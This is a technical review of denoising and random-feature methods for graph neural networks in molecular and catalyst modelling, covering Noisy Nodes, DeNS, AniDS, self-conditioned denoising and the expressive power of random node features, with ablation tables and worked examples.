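About three quarters of the total improvement comes from the step that adds the position target, before any noise is added. But that step also triples the number of blocks, and the next step, which adds noise, also doubles the number of epochs, so neither step isolates the effect of one change. The noise step helps mainly with new adsorbates, reducing the error by 8 to 9%, compared with less than 2% for familiar ones.

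That last gain is somewhat uncertain because *Equiformer* reports no test score for the model with the position target alone, so the benefit of the noise can be measured only on validation data. The model with noise had an average error of 0.466 eV on the test set, compared with 0.441 eV in validation, and nearly all of the increase was on new adsorbates.

*GeoTMI* (2023) also trained an Equiformer with and without Noisy Nodes, and errors were lower with Noisy Nodes. The baseline lacked both the noise and the position target, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Adding a loss that trains the network to also predict the energy from the relaxed structure gave a larger improvement.

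The extra target can change which network looks best. *EquiformerV2* (2023) reports that its network, which represents directions in finer detail than the original Equiformer, overfits and does worse than the original when it trains only on energies, but does better with the position target and Noisy Nodes. *EquiformerV3* (2026) keeps denoising, with an output for the noise at each node.

OC20 can also be used to test how well a network has learned the shape of the data, by having it predict the relaxed structure itself. On this task, Godwin and colleagues' network beat the only earlier direct method by 11 to 16%, measured by how close the atoms came to their true positions. But when the forces were calculated with quantum chemistry, 0.0% of the predicted structures had forces below 0.05 eV per ångström. This test is strict, because an error of a few thousandths of an ångström in a stiff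 bond is enough to fail it. Still, the network had learned only roughly where equilibrium structures lie, and that was enough to improve its energy predictions.

### Smaller gains without 3D positions

Godwin and colleagues also tested Noisy Nodes on three OGB datasets without 3D positions. For the two molecular datasets, they used a message-passing neural network (MPNN) that has a virtual node and updates vectors for edges as well as nodes. For ogbn-arxiv, they used a GCN with residual connections and added noise by setting random input features to zero.

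| Dataset and metric | Network | Without Noisy Nodes | With Noisy Nodes | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCQM4M, mean absolute error (eV) | 50-layer MPNN | 0.1236 ± 0.0001 | 0.1218 ± 0.0001 | 40 |
| ogbg-molpcba, average precision (%) | 16-layer MPNN | 27.6 ± 0.4 | 28.1 ± 0.2 | 3.5 |
| ogbn-arxiv, accuracy (%) | 4-layer GCN | 72.39 ± 0.2 | 72.52 ± 0.3 | 1.1 |

The last column assumes that the ± values are standard deviations over ten runs. If they are, the 1.5% reduction in error on PCQM4M is certainly real, and the improvement on ogbg-molpcba very probably is. The difference on ogbn-arxiv could easily be chance, and it is much smaller than the 0.7-point gap between the GCN with residual connections and a standard four-layer GCN.

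Godwin and colleagues write that, on PCQM4M, using more than 16 layers did not help without Noisy Nodes. Their 50-layer network without Noisy Nodes had an error of 0.1236, so a 16-layer one should have had an error no higher than that. But their 16-layer network with Noisy Nodes had an error of 0.1249. If the claim and the reported errors are correct, Noisy Nodes made the 16-layer network worse and helped only the deeper one.

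On ogbg-molpcba, the flip rate had only a mild effect. An eight-layer network scored 27.8% with a flip rate of 1%, 28.1% with 5% and 27.7% with 20%. Combining Noisy Nodes with randomly dropped edges gave 27.8%, and with dropped nodes 28.2%, so neither combination clearly improved on Noisy Nodes alone.

The best independent ablation comes from GPS++, a network that combines message passing with attention between all atoms. Masters, Maddrell-Mander and colleagues (2022), in *GPS++*, describe the version that won the molecular track of a large OGB competition with an ensemble of 112 models, each trained with a denoising task. A later paper of the same name by Masters, Dean and colleagues (2023) removes one component at a time and averages five runs. The dataset, PCQM4Mv2, is a revised PCQM4M that gives 3D positions for the training molecules only. The full model has a validation error of 77.2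 meV:

| Removed from training | Change in validation error (meV) | Change in training error (meV) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and denoising on 3D positions | +1.6 | +3.6 |
| Noisy Nodes on atom categories | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| The same on bond categories | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Denoising positions thus helps more than twice as much as denoising atom categories in the same network and on the same molecules. It helps even though the validation molecules have no positions. Denoising bonds makes almost no difference, and Masters and colleagues suggest this is because the few bond features are too easy to reconstruct. The table doesn't include the spread between runs, so a difference of 0.1 meV may be due to chance.

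Removing position denoising raised the training error by 3.6 meV. This is surprising because a regulariser normally makes the training data harder to fit, so removing it should lower the error. In this network, the denoising task seems to help the model learn useful features, besides any effect it has on overfitting.

### Why positions gain more than categories

In OC20 the label is the energy of the relaxed structure, so adding noise to the starting positions leaves the label correct as long as the atoms would still relax to the same arrangement. This makes noise as large as 0.3 ångström usable. Flipping an atom's element, by contrast, produces a different molecule. At a 5% flip rate, the chance that all 14 atoms in a molecule keep their correct element is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, so about half of the training molecules contain at least one wrong element but keep the original label. The 1% rate in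 GPS++ lowers that share to 13%.

The targets also differ in how much the network can learn from them. An OC20 system has one energy but more than 70 atoms on average, so the relaxed positions supply over 200 additional numbers, although some atoms in the catalyst stay fixed. To predict these positions, the network must learn how atoms attract and repel each other, which also determines the energy. With flipped categories, 95% of the targets equal the input, so the network can predict them by copying. It can still learn from the rest, for example when an atom labelled oxygen has four bonds and must be another element, but many substitutions are chemically plausible and give no information about the original.

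Part of the contrast may come from the baselines. Without Noisy Nodes, the GNS was not competitive on molecules, so it had plenty of room to improve. GPS++ was already well tuned and had over three million labelled molecules, and even position denoising reduced its error by only about 2%. *Generalizing Denoising to Non-Equilibrium Structures Improves Equivariant Force Fields* (2024), which extends the method to structures away from equilibrium, predicts less benefit when the training set already contains many structures along relaxation paths.

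### Settings and limits

Godwin and colleagues chose each noise scale by trying about ten values, guided by how much the features vary. These searches can use shallow networks, which saves a great deal of computation, since their 100-layer OC20 model took seven days to train on eight TPUs. Their main settings were:

| Dataset | Noise | Denoising loss | Weight $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC20 | Random point on the path, plus Gaussian noise of 0.3 Å | Squared error | 1 |
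| QM9 | Gaussian noise of 0.02 Å | Squared error | 0.1, or 0.01 for four energy-related properties |
| PCQM4M | 5% of atom and bond categories flipped | Cross-entropy | 0.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 5% or 10% of input features set to zero | Squared error | 0.1 |

The paper gives two rates for ogbn-arxiv, 10% in the text and 5% in the list of settings. The loss weights are not comparable between datasets because the losses have different units and sizes. GPS++ gives the denoising loss for atoms 1.2 times the weight of the main loss. *Equiformer* starts the weight of the position loss at 15 and lowers it steadily to 1, so this loss dominates early in training and the energy counts for more later.

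Godwin and colleagues warn that results can be sensitive to the form of the noise and the balance between the two losses. For OC20, choosing the random point by interpolating between the initial and relaxed positions gave an error of 0.45 eV on familiar systems, while sampling it from the recorded relaxation path gave 0.47 eV. They also note that adding layers helps less as networks get deeper, and that very deep networks are too slow for uses such as molecular dynamics, which need a new prediction at every time step.

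They had not tested the method on small datasets, which matters for experimental data, where labels are scarce. They also had not combined it with more specialised 3D networks, which they thought might need a different denoising target, such as the distances between atoms. *Equiformer* has since shown that predicting displacements works in at least one such network. *Molecular Geometry-aware Transformer for accurate 3D Atomic System modeling* (2023) uses both kinds of target on OC20, training one output to predict each atom's displacement and another to predict the relaxed length of each edge.

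The physical argument for denoising also requires clean structures that are at a local energy minimum. If the clean structure is not at equilibrium, a random displacement may lower its energy, and the network can no longer infer the clean positions just by finding the nearest stable arrangement.

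## Denoising in models of atomic forces

Atoms in motion are almost never at an energy minimum, so a network that simulates them has to predict forces on structures away from equilibrium. Adding a denoising loss can reduce the error on this task by a fifth, but it can also more than double it. The result depends largely on whether the network is given enough information to determine which clean structure to recover.

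### Predicting energy and forces

A machine-learned force field predicts the total energy of a set of atoms and the force on each atom from their types and positions. The force is the negative gradient of the energy with respect to the atom's position, so it points in the direction the energy falls fastest. For an atom on a spring with stiffness $k$ and rest position $x_0$, the energy is $\tfrac12 k(x-x_0)^2$ and the force is $-k(x-x_0)$. With a stiffness of 10 eV/Å² and a displacement of 0.2 Å, the energy is 0.2 eV and the force is −2 eV/Å.

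Chemists use the predicted forces to simulate how atoms move over time or to relax a structure. The training labels come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-chemical method that is accurate but slow. Some networks output the forces directly from the node vectors, while others differentiate the predicted energy. Either way, a typical loss for $N$ atoms with energy $E$ and forces $f_i$ is

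$$\lambda_E\,|\hat E - E| + \lambda_F\,\frac1N\sum_i \lVert \hat f_i - f_i\rVert^2$$

where hats mark the predictions and the two constants set the balance between them.

Adding noise to the inputs without changing the labels is poorly suited to predicting atomic forces. Godwin and colleagues used a noise scale of 0.02 Å on QM9. A carbon–hydrogen bond has a stiffness of about 30 eV/Å², so moving the hydrogen that far along the bond changes the force by about 0.6 eV/Å. The old label would then be wrong by about 30 times the average error of good networks on OC20, which is around 0.02 eV/Å.

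### Why a denoiser resembles a force field

Zaidi, Schaarschmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-training via Denoising for Molecular Property Prediction*, argue that a network can learn something like a force field from equilibrium structures alone, without force labels. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the equilibrium structures, each a list of all atom positions. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a structure $x_i$ to get $\tilde x$, and train the network to predict $(x_i-\tilde x)/\sigma^2$, the correction divided by the noise variance.

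With a squared loss, the best prediction is the average of this target over all the clean structures that could have produced $\tilde x$:

$$g^*(\tilde x) = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{x_i-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}, \qquad w_i = \frac{q(\tilde x\mid x_i)}{\sum_j q(\tilde x\mid x_j)}$$

Here $q(\tilde x\mid x_i)$ is the Gaussian density around structure $i$, and $w_i$ is the probability that $\tilde x$ came from it. The density of all noisy structures, $q(\tilde x)$, is the average of these Gaussians. Differentiating one Gaussian multiplies it by $(x_i-\tilde x)/\sigma^2$, so the gradient of $\log q$ is exactly the weighted average above:

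$$g^*(\tilde x) = \nabla \log q(\tilde x)$$

The link to forces comes from statistical physics. At temperature $T$, a structure with energy $E(x)$ occurs with a probability proportional to $\exp(-E(x)/k_BT)$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. This is the Boltzmann distribution, and the gradient of its logarithm is

$$\nabla\log p(x) = -\frac{\nabla E(x)}{k_BT} = \frac{F(x)}{k_BT}$$

where $F$ is the force. If $q$ is close to $p$, the best denoiser is therefore proportional to the force field.

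The first result is exact, but the step from $q$ to $p$ is a rough approximation. Around a single equilibrium structure, $q$ describes atoms on identical springs with stiffness $k_BT/\sigma^2$ in every direction. At room temperature $k_BT$ is about 0.026 eV, so noise of 0.02 Å implies a stiffness of 65 eV/Å². That is about twice the stiffness of a carbon–hydrogen bond along its length, and far more than its stiffness when the hydrogen moves sideways. The denoiser learns the position of the minimum from the data, but the chosen noise sets the shape of the learned energy surface around it.

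Because the network cannot detect a shift that all the atoms share, Zaidi and colleagues recommend subtracting the average displacement from the noise.

### Pre-training on equilibrium structures

Unlike Noisy Nodes, the method of Zaidi and colleagues uses denoising as pre-training on a large set of unlabelled structures, then fine-tunes the network on a smaller labelled dataset. Their main pre-training set was PCQM4Mv2, which contains 3.4 million organic molecules at equilibrium. They used the Graph Network Simulator (GNS), an improved version called GNS-TAT, and TorchMD-NET, an attention-based network whose internal vectors rotate with the molecule.

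| Task and unit | Network | Pre-training data | Error without pre-training | Error with pre-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9, HOMO energy (meV) | GNS-TAT, Noisy Nodes | PCQM4Mv2 | 17.3 | 14.9 | −14% |
| QM9, HOMO energy (meV) | TorchMD-NET, Noisy Nodes | PCQM4Mv2 | 18.1 | 15.6 | −14% |
| DES15K, interaction energy (kcal/mol) | TorchMD-NET | PCQM4Mv2 | 0.721 | 0.406 | −44% |
| Aspirin, forces (kcal/mol/Å) | TorchMD-NET | PCQM4Mv2 | 0.268 | 0.222 | −17% |
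| OC20, forces, familiar systems (eV/Å) | GNS | OC20 | 0.0332 | 0.0282 | −15% |
| OC20, forces, new adsorbates and catalysts (eV/Å) | GNS | OC20 | 0.0406 | 0.0382 | −6% |
| OC20, relaxed energy (eV) | GNS, Noisy Nodes | PCQM4Mv2 | 0.442 | 0.437 | −1% |

The HOMO energy is the energy of the highest occupied electron orbital. DES15K contains about 15,000 pairs of interacting molecules, with labels from a method that is more accurate than DFT but needs more computation. The large gain on DES15K fits a pattern that Zaidi and colleagues also found on QM9, where pre-training helped more as they reduced the amount of labelled data.

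Pre-training on PCQM4Mv2 had almost no effect on predictions of relaxed energies in OC20. The catalysts in OC20 are inorganic surfaces, and PCQM4Mv2 contains less than 30% of their elements. Pre-training on OC20's own relaxed structures made later training converge much faster, but the final error was about the same, because Noisy Nodes already used the same structures and denoising task.

Zaidi and colleagues also tested the pre-trained features directly by freezing the network and training only a small output module, which reached a HOMO error of 40 meV. The same module on top of a randomly initialised network had an error above 100 meV. Denoising had therefore produced useful features, although the pre-training for QM9 also included predicting masked atom types, which may explain part of the improvement.

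### Why denoising fails away from equilibrium

For structures away from equilibrium, the denoising target is no longer the nearest stable arrangement, and several clean structures may fit the same noisy one. Suppose an atom on the spring described above relaxes from 1.30 to 1.00, and the training data include its positions at 1.20 and 1.10. If noise moves it to 1.15, the correction could be +0.05, back to 1.20, or −0.05, back to 1.10. The best prediction is the average, zero, so the network learns nothing from the example.

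The link to forces also fails here. The true force at 1.15 is −1.5 eV/Å, but the gradient of the log density is zero if the two clean positions are equally common. Structures from a relaxation path do not follow a Boltzmann distribution, because their frequency depends on how the relaxation algorithm moved the atoms.

*Generalizing Denoising to Non-Equilibrium Structures Improves Equivariant Force Fields* introduces DeNS (denoising non-equilibrium structures), which resolves the ambiguity by giving the network the forces on the clean structure as an extra input. In the example, the force is −2 eV/Å at 1.20 and −1 eV/Å at 1.10, so the network can tell the two structures apart. Equilibrium structures are the special case in which the extra input is zero.

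### DeNS step by step

DeNS adds a denoising task to ordinary training on energies and forces. For each structure in a batch:

1. With probability $p$, choose the denoising task. Otherwise, train on the clean structure with the ordinary loss.
2. For denoising, pick a random share $r$ of the atoms and add Gaussian noise to their positions.
3. Give the network the noisy structure, along with the original forces on the atoms that moved.
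4. For those atoms, predict the noise. For the other atoms, which receive no force input, predict the original forces.
5. Predict the energy of the original structure.

If the noise affects every atom, the loss for a denoising example is

$$\lambda_E\,|\hat E(\tilde x, F) - E| + \lambda_D\,\frac1N\sum_i\Big\lVert \frac{\epsilon_i}{\sigma} - \hat\epsilon_i(\tilde x, F)\Big\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the displacement of atom $i$ and $\hat\epsilon_i$ the prediction for it. Dividing by $\sigma$ keeps the target at the same size for any noise scale. With partial corruption, the second term covers only the moved atoms, and the ordinary force loss covers the rest.

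The force labels for the unmoved atoms are slightly wrong for the noisy structure, because their neighbours have shifted. The network can still predict these labels if it uses the forces on the neighbours to infer the neighbours' original positions. This is harder when more atoms move, which is a reason to keep $r$ well below 1. The DeNS paper also suggests that, with noise on every atom, several structures may still match the given forces.

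At test time, the network receives clean positions and no forces, as in the ordinary task. To add forces to the node vectors, it helps if those vectors already contain components that rotate with the molecule, so the method suits equivariant networks such as Equiformer. The settings were:

| Dataset | Training structures | Probability $p$ | Share of atoms $r$ | Noise (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC20, small subset | 2 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1–0.15 |
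| OC20, full | about 172 million | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| OC22 | 8.2 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| MD17 | 950 per molecule | 0.25 (toluene 0.125) | 0.25 | 0.05 (toluene 0.025) |

OC22 covers catalysts made of metal oxides. MD17 contains simulations of small organic molecules, with a separate network for each.

### What each part of DeNS contributes

The ablation on the small OC20 subset trained EquiformerV2 for 12 epochs:

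| Training | Force error (meV/Å) | Energy error (meV) |
|---|---|---|
| Without DeNS | 20.46 | 285 |
| DeNS | 19.09 | 269 |
| DeNS without force inputs | 21.32 | 278 |
| DeNS without the energy loss on noisy structures | 18.87 | 285 |
| DeNS with noise on every atom | 19.54 | 279 |

Compared with ordinary training, denoising made force predictions 4% worse without force inputs and 7% better with them. The whole improvement in energy predictions seems to come from the energy loss on noisy structures, since without that loss the energy error was the same as without DeNS.

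Force inputs mattered even more on MD17, where there is far less data. These are the force errors in meV/Å for four of the eight molecules:

| Training | Aspirin | Naphthalene | Salicylic acid | Toluene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without DeNS | 7.2 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| DeNS | 5.7 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| DeNS without force inputs | 9.1 | 6.1 | 10.6 | 2.0 |

Denoising without force inputs worsened force predictions for five of the eight molecules, left them unchanged for one and slightly improved them for two. The full method improved predictions for seven and left those for uracil unchanged.

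### Accuracy and training time

On the small OC20 subset, training for 12 epochs with DeNS gave lower errors than training for 30 epochs without it, and took 1,501 GPU-hours instead of 3,495. The claim that DeNS cuts training time by a factor of 2.3 is based on this comparison. For the same number of epochs, training with DeNS takes about 7% longer. After 30 epochs, the force error was 18.02 meV/Å with DeNS and 19.42 meV/Å without it, so the benefit remained with longer training.

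On MD17, Equiformer with DeNS needed 19 GPU-hours per molecule. A version with finer directional detail but no DeNS needed 59 and had larger force errors on all eight molecules. Lower force errors did not always make simulations reliable. For naphthalene, DeNS reduced the force error by about a fifth, but simulations still became unstable. Their stability score rose from 134 to 157 out of 300.

On OC22, DeNS lowered validation errors by about 10% for familiar systems. For unfamiliar ones, it lowered the force error by 12% and the energy error by 15%. The gain was smaller on the full OC20 dataset, where the force error fell from 15.0 to 14.0 meV/Å and the energy error from 227 to 222 meV. Part of that gain may come from extra training, because the DeNS model trained for two epochs instead of one.

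Denoising has since spread to models of crystals. *MatRIS* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to pre-train the medium and large versions of a network that works with distances and angles rather than rotating vectors. The paper lists three other recent models that use denoising, including one trained with DeNS. On a benchmark for finding stable crystals, the large MatRIS model scores 0.847 and the DeNS model 0.815 on F1, which balances missed crystals against false alarms. The two models differ in architecture as well as training, so comparing their scores does not measure what denoising contributed to either.

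### Do the noise vectors resemble forces?

Perez, Carretero López and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Conditioned Denoising for Atomistic Representation Learning*, doubt that the link to forces explains why denoising works. They cite an earlier finding that noise vectors correlate poorly with DFT forces, even for equilibrium structures.

This is expected, because the derivation assumes identical springs. If an atom has a stiffness of 30 eV/Å² along its bond and 1 eV/Å² across it, and is moved by 0.03 Å in both directions, the denoising correction points back at 45° to the bond. The force is −0.9 eV/Å along the bond and −0.03 eV/Å across it, so it points almost exactly along the bond. The mismatch is greater in a large molecule, which has a few stiff directions and many soft ones.

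One remedy is to use less noise in stiff directions. Near a minimum, thermal motion has a variance of $k_BT/k$ in a direction with stiffness $k$. If the noise has this variance, dividing the correction by it gives the true force over $k_BT$. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning 3D Anisotropic Noise Distributions Improves Molecular Force Field Modeling*, move towards this with AniDS, in which a second network chooses the noise for each atom. Its covariance matrix is

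$$\Sigma_i = a_i\Big(I - \sum_j \gamma_{ij}\,u_{ij}u_{ij}^\top\Big)$$

where $u_{ij}$ is the unit vector between atom $i$ and its neighbour $j$, $a_i$ sets the overall variance and the positive weights $\gamma_{ij}$ add up to less than 1. With $a_i = 0.01$ Å² and a single neighbour with weight 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.1 Å across the bond and 0.05 Å along it. An extra penalty stops the noise from shrinking to nothing. AniDS also borrows force inputs and partial corruption from DeNS.

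Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of noise by pre-training EquiformerV2 on PCQM4Mv2 and fine-tuning it on aspirin, with force errors in kcal/mol/Å:

| Noise | Denoising in pre-training only | Denoising in pre-training and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every atom and direction | 0.142 | 0.118 |
| Learned scale for each atom | 0.140 | 0.114 |
| AniDS with more noise along bonds | 0.139 | 0.113 |
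| AniDS | 0.137 | 0.112 |

Without pre-training or denoising, the error was 0.193. Ordinary noise therefore accounts for over 90% of the total improvement. Reversing the sign of the correction (third row) puts more noise in the directions that should physically have less, and the result is almost as good. This suggests that it matters little whether the noise is physically realistic, at least for aspirin.

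AniDS also has lower errors than DeNS in the main results, by an average of 8.9% for forces on MD17 and 6.2% on OC22. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the noise, because the AniDS model for MD17 has a different architecture from the DeNS model and was pre-trained on PCQM4Mv2, while the OC22 run starts from a model already trained with DeNS.

### Self-conditioned denoising

Perez and colleagues propose another way to identify the clean structure, one that needs no force labels. In self-conditioned denoising (SCD), the network runs twice at each training step. The first run takes the clean structure, with 0.005 Å of noise added to limit overfitting, and compresses it into a single vector. The second takes that vector and a copy of the structure with 0.04 Å of noise, and predicts the noise on each atom. Both runs use the same weights, and the denoising loss trains them together.

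The vector could store the clean positions and make the task trivial. Perez and colleagues discourage this by applying strong regularisation and withholding the vector for a random 20% of examples. The vector also stays the same when the molecule rotates or its atoms change order, which makes exact positions hard to store. After pre-training, the network needs only one run and no extra input.

SCD's reported QM9 errors are 20% to 45% lower than those from ordinary denoising pre-training on nine of ten properties, and 5% higher on the tenth. For the HOMO energy, SCD's error is 12.7 meV, compared with 17.7 meV for ordinary pre-training, a reduction of 28%. The reduction is 19% when compared with the 15.6 meV that Zaidi and colleagues themselves reported for TorchMD-NET with pre-training and Noisy Nodes. This comparison is fairer because SCD's fine-tuning for this property also includes a denoising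 loss.

SCD can also learn from structures away from equilibrium. Perez and colleagues pre-trained two networks on the same four million structures from OMol25, a large and varied set of DFT calculations, using SCD for one and energy and force labels for the other:

| Pre-training | QM9, HOMO energy (meV) | Crystals, band gap (eV) | Proteins, binding affinity (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCD, no labels | 12.8 | 0.136 | 1.175 |
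| Energies and forces | 13.6 | 0.134 | 1.187 |

The two methods perform about equally, with one run for each result. This is encouraging for structures without DFT labels, but a run with ordinary denoising on the same structures would have shown more directly whether the extra vector resolves the ambiguity.

The benefit for force prediction is weaker. When the network predicted forces directly on OMol25, SCD pre-training reduced the error from 44.8 to 42.9 meV/Å, while doubling the number of ordinary training steps instead reduced it to 42.6. On MD17, SCD pre-training did about as well as ordinary denoising for aspirin, but worse than no pre-training for ethanol and malonaldehyde. Perez and colleagues suggest that this is because the pre-training set contained only equilibrium structures.

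Their evidence that denoising can harm a network trained on true forces comes from fine-tuning on QM9. Starting from the network pre-trained on energies and forces, they fine-tuned once with noise of 0.005 Å and a denoising loss, and once with the noise set to zero. Adding the noise raised the HOMO error from 13.6 to 15.0 meV and the internal energy error from 3.40 to 10.2 meV. They take this as a sign that the denoising target has little in common with forces.

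That does not contradict the DeNS results, because the harm appeared in predictions of molecular properties at equilibrium, not forces, and the network had no force inputs during denoising. The large increase for internal energy may not be due to the earlier force training, because Perez and colleagues also leave out noise and denoising when they fine-tune SCD models on this property. Such harm is not inevitable, since Zaidi and colleagues fine-tuned GNS-TAT with ten times as much noise and reached an error of 5.76 meV, compared with 6.39 meV without pre-training.

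### Pre-training, an added loss or neither

Pre-training is most useful when labels are scarce and a large set of similar structures is available, though a few hundred thousand structures can be enough. Pre-training SCD on a random 300,000 molecules from PCQM4Mv2 gave a HOMO error of 13.0 meV, close to the 12.7 meV from all 3.4 million. It matters more that the structures contain the right elements. For predicting the band gaps of crystals, pre-training SCD on 675,000 crystals lowered the error by 34%, while pre-training it on PCQM4Mv2 lowered the error by only 6%.

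An added denoising loss needs no second dataset. Noisy Nodes is the simpler choice for target structures at equilibrium, and DeNS suits non-equilibrium structures that have force labels. Each batch should mix denoising with the ordinary task, because on MD17, alternating between them from step to step gave no improvement over training without DeNS. Gradually reducing the weight of the denoising loss to zero also helped on MD17. The added loss can still help after pre-training. In the aspirin experiments, keeping ordinary denoising during fine-tuning lowered the error by a further 17%.

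It is better to leave denoising out when the structures are away from equilibrium and the network receives neither forces nor other information that identifies the clean structure. For a network already trained on forces, fine-tuning without noise is the better starting point, and a denoising loss should be added only if it improves on that result. If labelled structures are plentiful, longer ordinary training may achieve as much, so the comparison should give both methods the same GPU-hours.

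## Random node features as identifiers: greater expressive power and overfitting

Random node features, also called random node initialisation (RNI), are useful only if the network keeps the noise and uses it to distinguish nodes, whereas denoising trains the network to remove it. In theory, RNI allows an ordinary GNN to approximate any function of a graph. On real datasets it usually lowers accuracy, because the network also learns from the particular random values each node gets. Two methods from 2025 avoid most of this loss and sometimes improve accuracy.

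### The 1-WL test

The 1-WL test, named after Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman, compares two graphs by colouring their nodes. Nodes with the same features start with the same colour. In each round, every node gets a new colour that depends on its old colour and on how many neighbours it has of each colour. If one graph ever has more nodes of some colour than the other, the graphs are certainly different. If the numbers still match when further rounds would no longer give different colours to nodes that share one, the test cannot distinguish the graphs.

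In the three-node path A–B–C with identical features, B has two neighbours and the others have one, so B gets a different colour from A and C after the first round. The test cannot distinguish two separate triangles from one hexagon, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours of its own colour, so all the nodes keep the same colour in every round.

A message-passing layer uses the same information as one round of the test. Nodes with the same colour after $k$ rounds therefore have the same vector after $k$ layers. Pooling can't distinguish the graphs either, because both contribute six copies of the same vector.

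Node features do not always solve the problem. Sato and colleagues give the example of a ring of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and a ring of six atoms that repeats the same sequence twice. In both rings, every carbon has one nitrogen and one oxygen neighbour. They also mention two real molecules, decalin and bicyclopentyl, which both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈. Decalin consists of two six-membered rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl of two five-membered rings joined by a bond. An ordinary GNN whose input is only atoms and bonds makes the same prediction for both molecules.

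### How random numbers reveal a triangle

Eight three-step walks start at each node of a triangle or a hexagon, because each step has two options. In the triangle, two of these walks return to the start, one in each direction, and six end at a neighbour. In the hexagon, six also end at a neighbour, but the other two end at the opposite node. Giving each node a random number makes this difference detectable, because only a walk that returns to the start ends at the starting node's number.

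A short calculation shows how a network can use this. Give each node $v$ a number $r_v$ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let each of three layers add up the numbers of a node's neighbours. Node $v$ then receives

$$\text{triangle: } 2r_v + 3(r_a+r_b), \qquad \text{hexagon: } 2r_o + 3(r_a+r_b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are its neighbours and $o$ is the opposite node. Multiply this by $r_v$. In the triangle, the first term becomes $2r_v^2 = 2$, while every other term in either graph is a product of two independent numbers and averages zero. The result therefore has a mean of 2 in the triangle and 0 in the hexagon. In any graph, the mean is the number of three-step walks that return to the node, which is twice the number of triangles it belongs to.

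A single draw is unreliable because the result has a standard deviation of 4.2 in the triangle and 4.7 in the hexagon. Averaging the results over 64 independent numbers per node reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 to 0.6. A cut-off at 1 then gives the wrong answer about 3 to 4% of the time.

Sato and colleagues describe a sharper test, in which the network checks whether any of the eight end values equals the starting value. One draw is then enough, unless two different nodes get the same number.

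### Procedure

1. Append one or more random numbers to each node's features, and keep the original features.
2. Draw new numbers in each training pass, and train with the ordinary loss.
3. Draw new numbers again at test time.
4. Repeat step 3 several times and average the predictions.

*Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features* (Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber, 2026) analyses the last step. Renumbering the nodes while keeping the list of random numbers fixed can change a single prediction. It does not change the expected prediction, provided that the random numbers are independent of the graph and their distribution does not depend on the order of the nodes. The average over $M$ draws approaches this expected prediction as $M$ grows, and its standard deviation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$. An older method, relational pooling, completely removes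 the dependence on node numbering by averaging over every possible assignment of a fixed set of identifiers, but even a graph with ten nodes has 3.6 million assignments.

Averaging over draws makes predictions more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If 70% of draws assign a molecule to the same class, a majority vote over 11 draws picks that class 92% of the time, whether or not it is correct.

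### Proofs of greater power

Sato and colleagues proved that, in graphs where no node has more than $\Delta$ neighbours, a GIN with random features can recognise any collection of local structures of any fixed radius. With high probability, it identifies exactly the nodes whose surroundings belong to the collection, which could be, for example, all surroundings that contain a triangle at the central node. The graph can be any size, even though the random numbers come from a fixed finite set, because only nodes close to each other need different numbers.

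Random features also break ties between identical nodes. A dominating set is a set of nodes such that every other node has a neighbour in it. If every node is joined to every other, any single node is a dominating set, but an ordinary GNN gives identical nodes identical outputs, so it has to select all of them or none. Sato and colleagues show that an ordinary GIN can guarantee only a dominating set within a factor of $\Delta+1$ of the minimum size, while random features reduce the factor to just above $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{\Delta+1}$, which is close to the best known for any fast algorithm. For $\Delta = 3$, the factors are 4 and about 2.08.

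They tested triangle detection on random graphs in which every node has three neighbours. Ordinary GINs cannot distinguish the nodes in these graphs and had a ROC-AUC of 0.5, while GINs with random features reached 0.908. The same networks, trained on 20-node graphs, scored 0.926 on 100-node graphs. Each node's number was one of 100 possible values, so repeats were practically certain in the larger graphs. The score on those graphs supports the claim that repeated values on distant nodes do no harm.

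Abboud and colleagues went further and proved universality. Let $f$ be any function that assigns a number to each graph with at most $n$ nodes and does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. For any error $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ above zero, there is a message-passing network with random features whose output $X(G)$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big(|f(G) - X(G)| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

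for every such graph $G$. The network also needs a step that combines information from all nodes, since message passing alone cannot connect separate parts of a graph.

The proof relies on random numbers almost always giving every node a different mark. A list of statements such as "the node marked 17 has an edge to the node marked 4" then describes the graph completely. Each statement involves only two nodes, and earlier work had shown that GNNs can check such statements. The network in the proof essentially stores a description of every possible graph together with its desired output. There are about 12 million different graphs with ten nodes, so such a network is far too large to build. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that it is small or that training will find it.

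### The EXP test

To test whether training can find such networks, Abboud and colleagues built EXP, a dataset of 600 pairs of graphs. Each graph encodes a logical formula, and the task is to predict whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false values for its variables makes it true. Only one formula in each pair is satisfiable, but the 1-WL test cannot distinguish the two graphs, so an ordinary GNN scores exactly 50%.

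A GCN with random features scored between 96.6% and 98.0%, depending on the distribution of the random numbers, and the standard normal distribution gave the best result. 3-GCN, a more powerful network that passes messages between groups of three nodes, reached 99.7% but needs much more memory. A 50-node graph contains 19,600 groups of three, so with 64 numbers per group, 3-GCN stores about 1.25 million numbers per layer, compared with 3,200 for the GCN.

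Learning was slower with random features. 3-GCN reached its best accuracy after about 10 epochs, while every version with random features took more than 100. Abboud and colleagues suggest that the network first has to learn to use the random numbers to detect structure, and then learn not to depend on their values. The results were also very sensitive to the learning rate, the activation function and the distribution of the random numbers.

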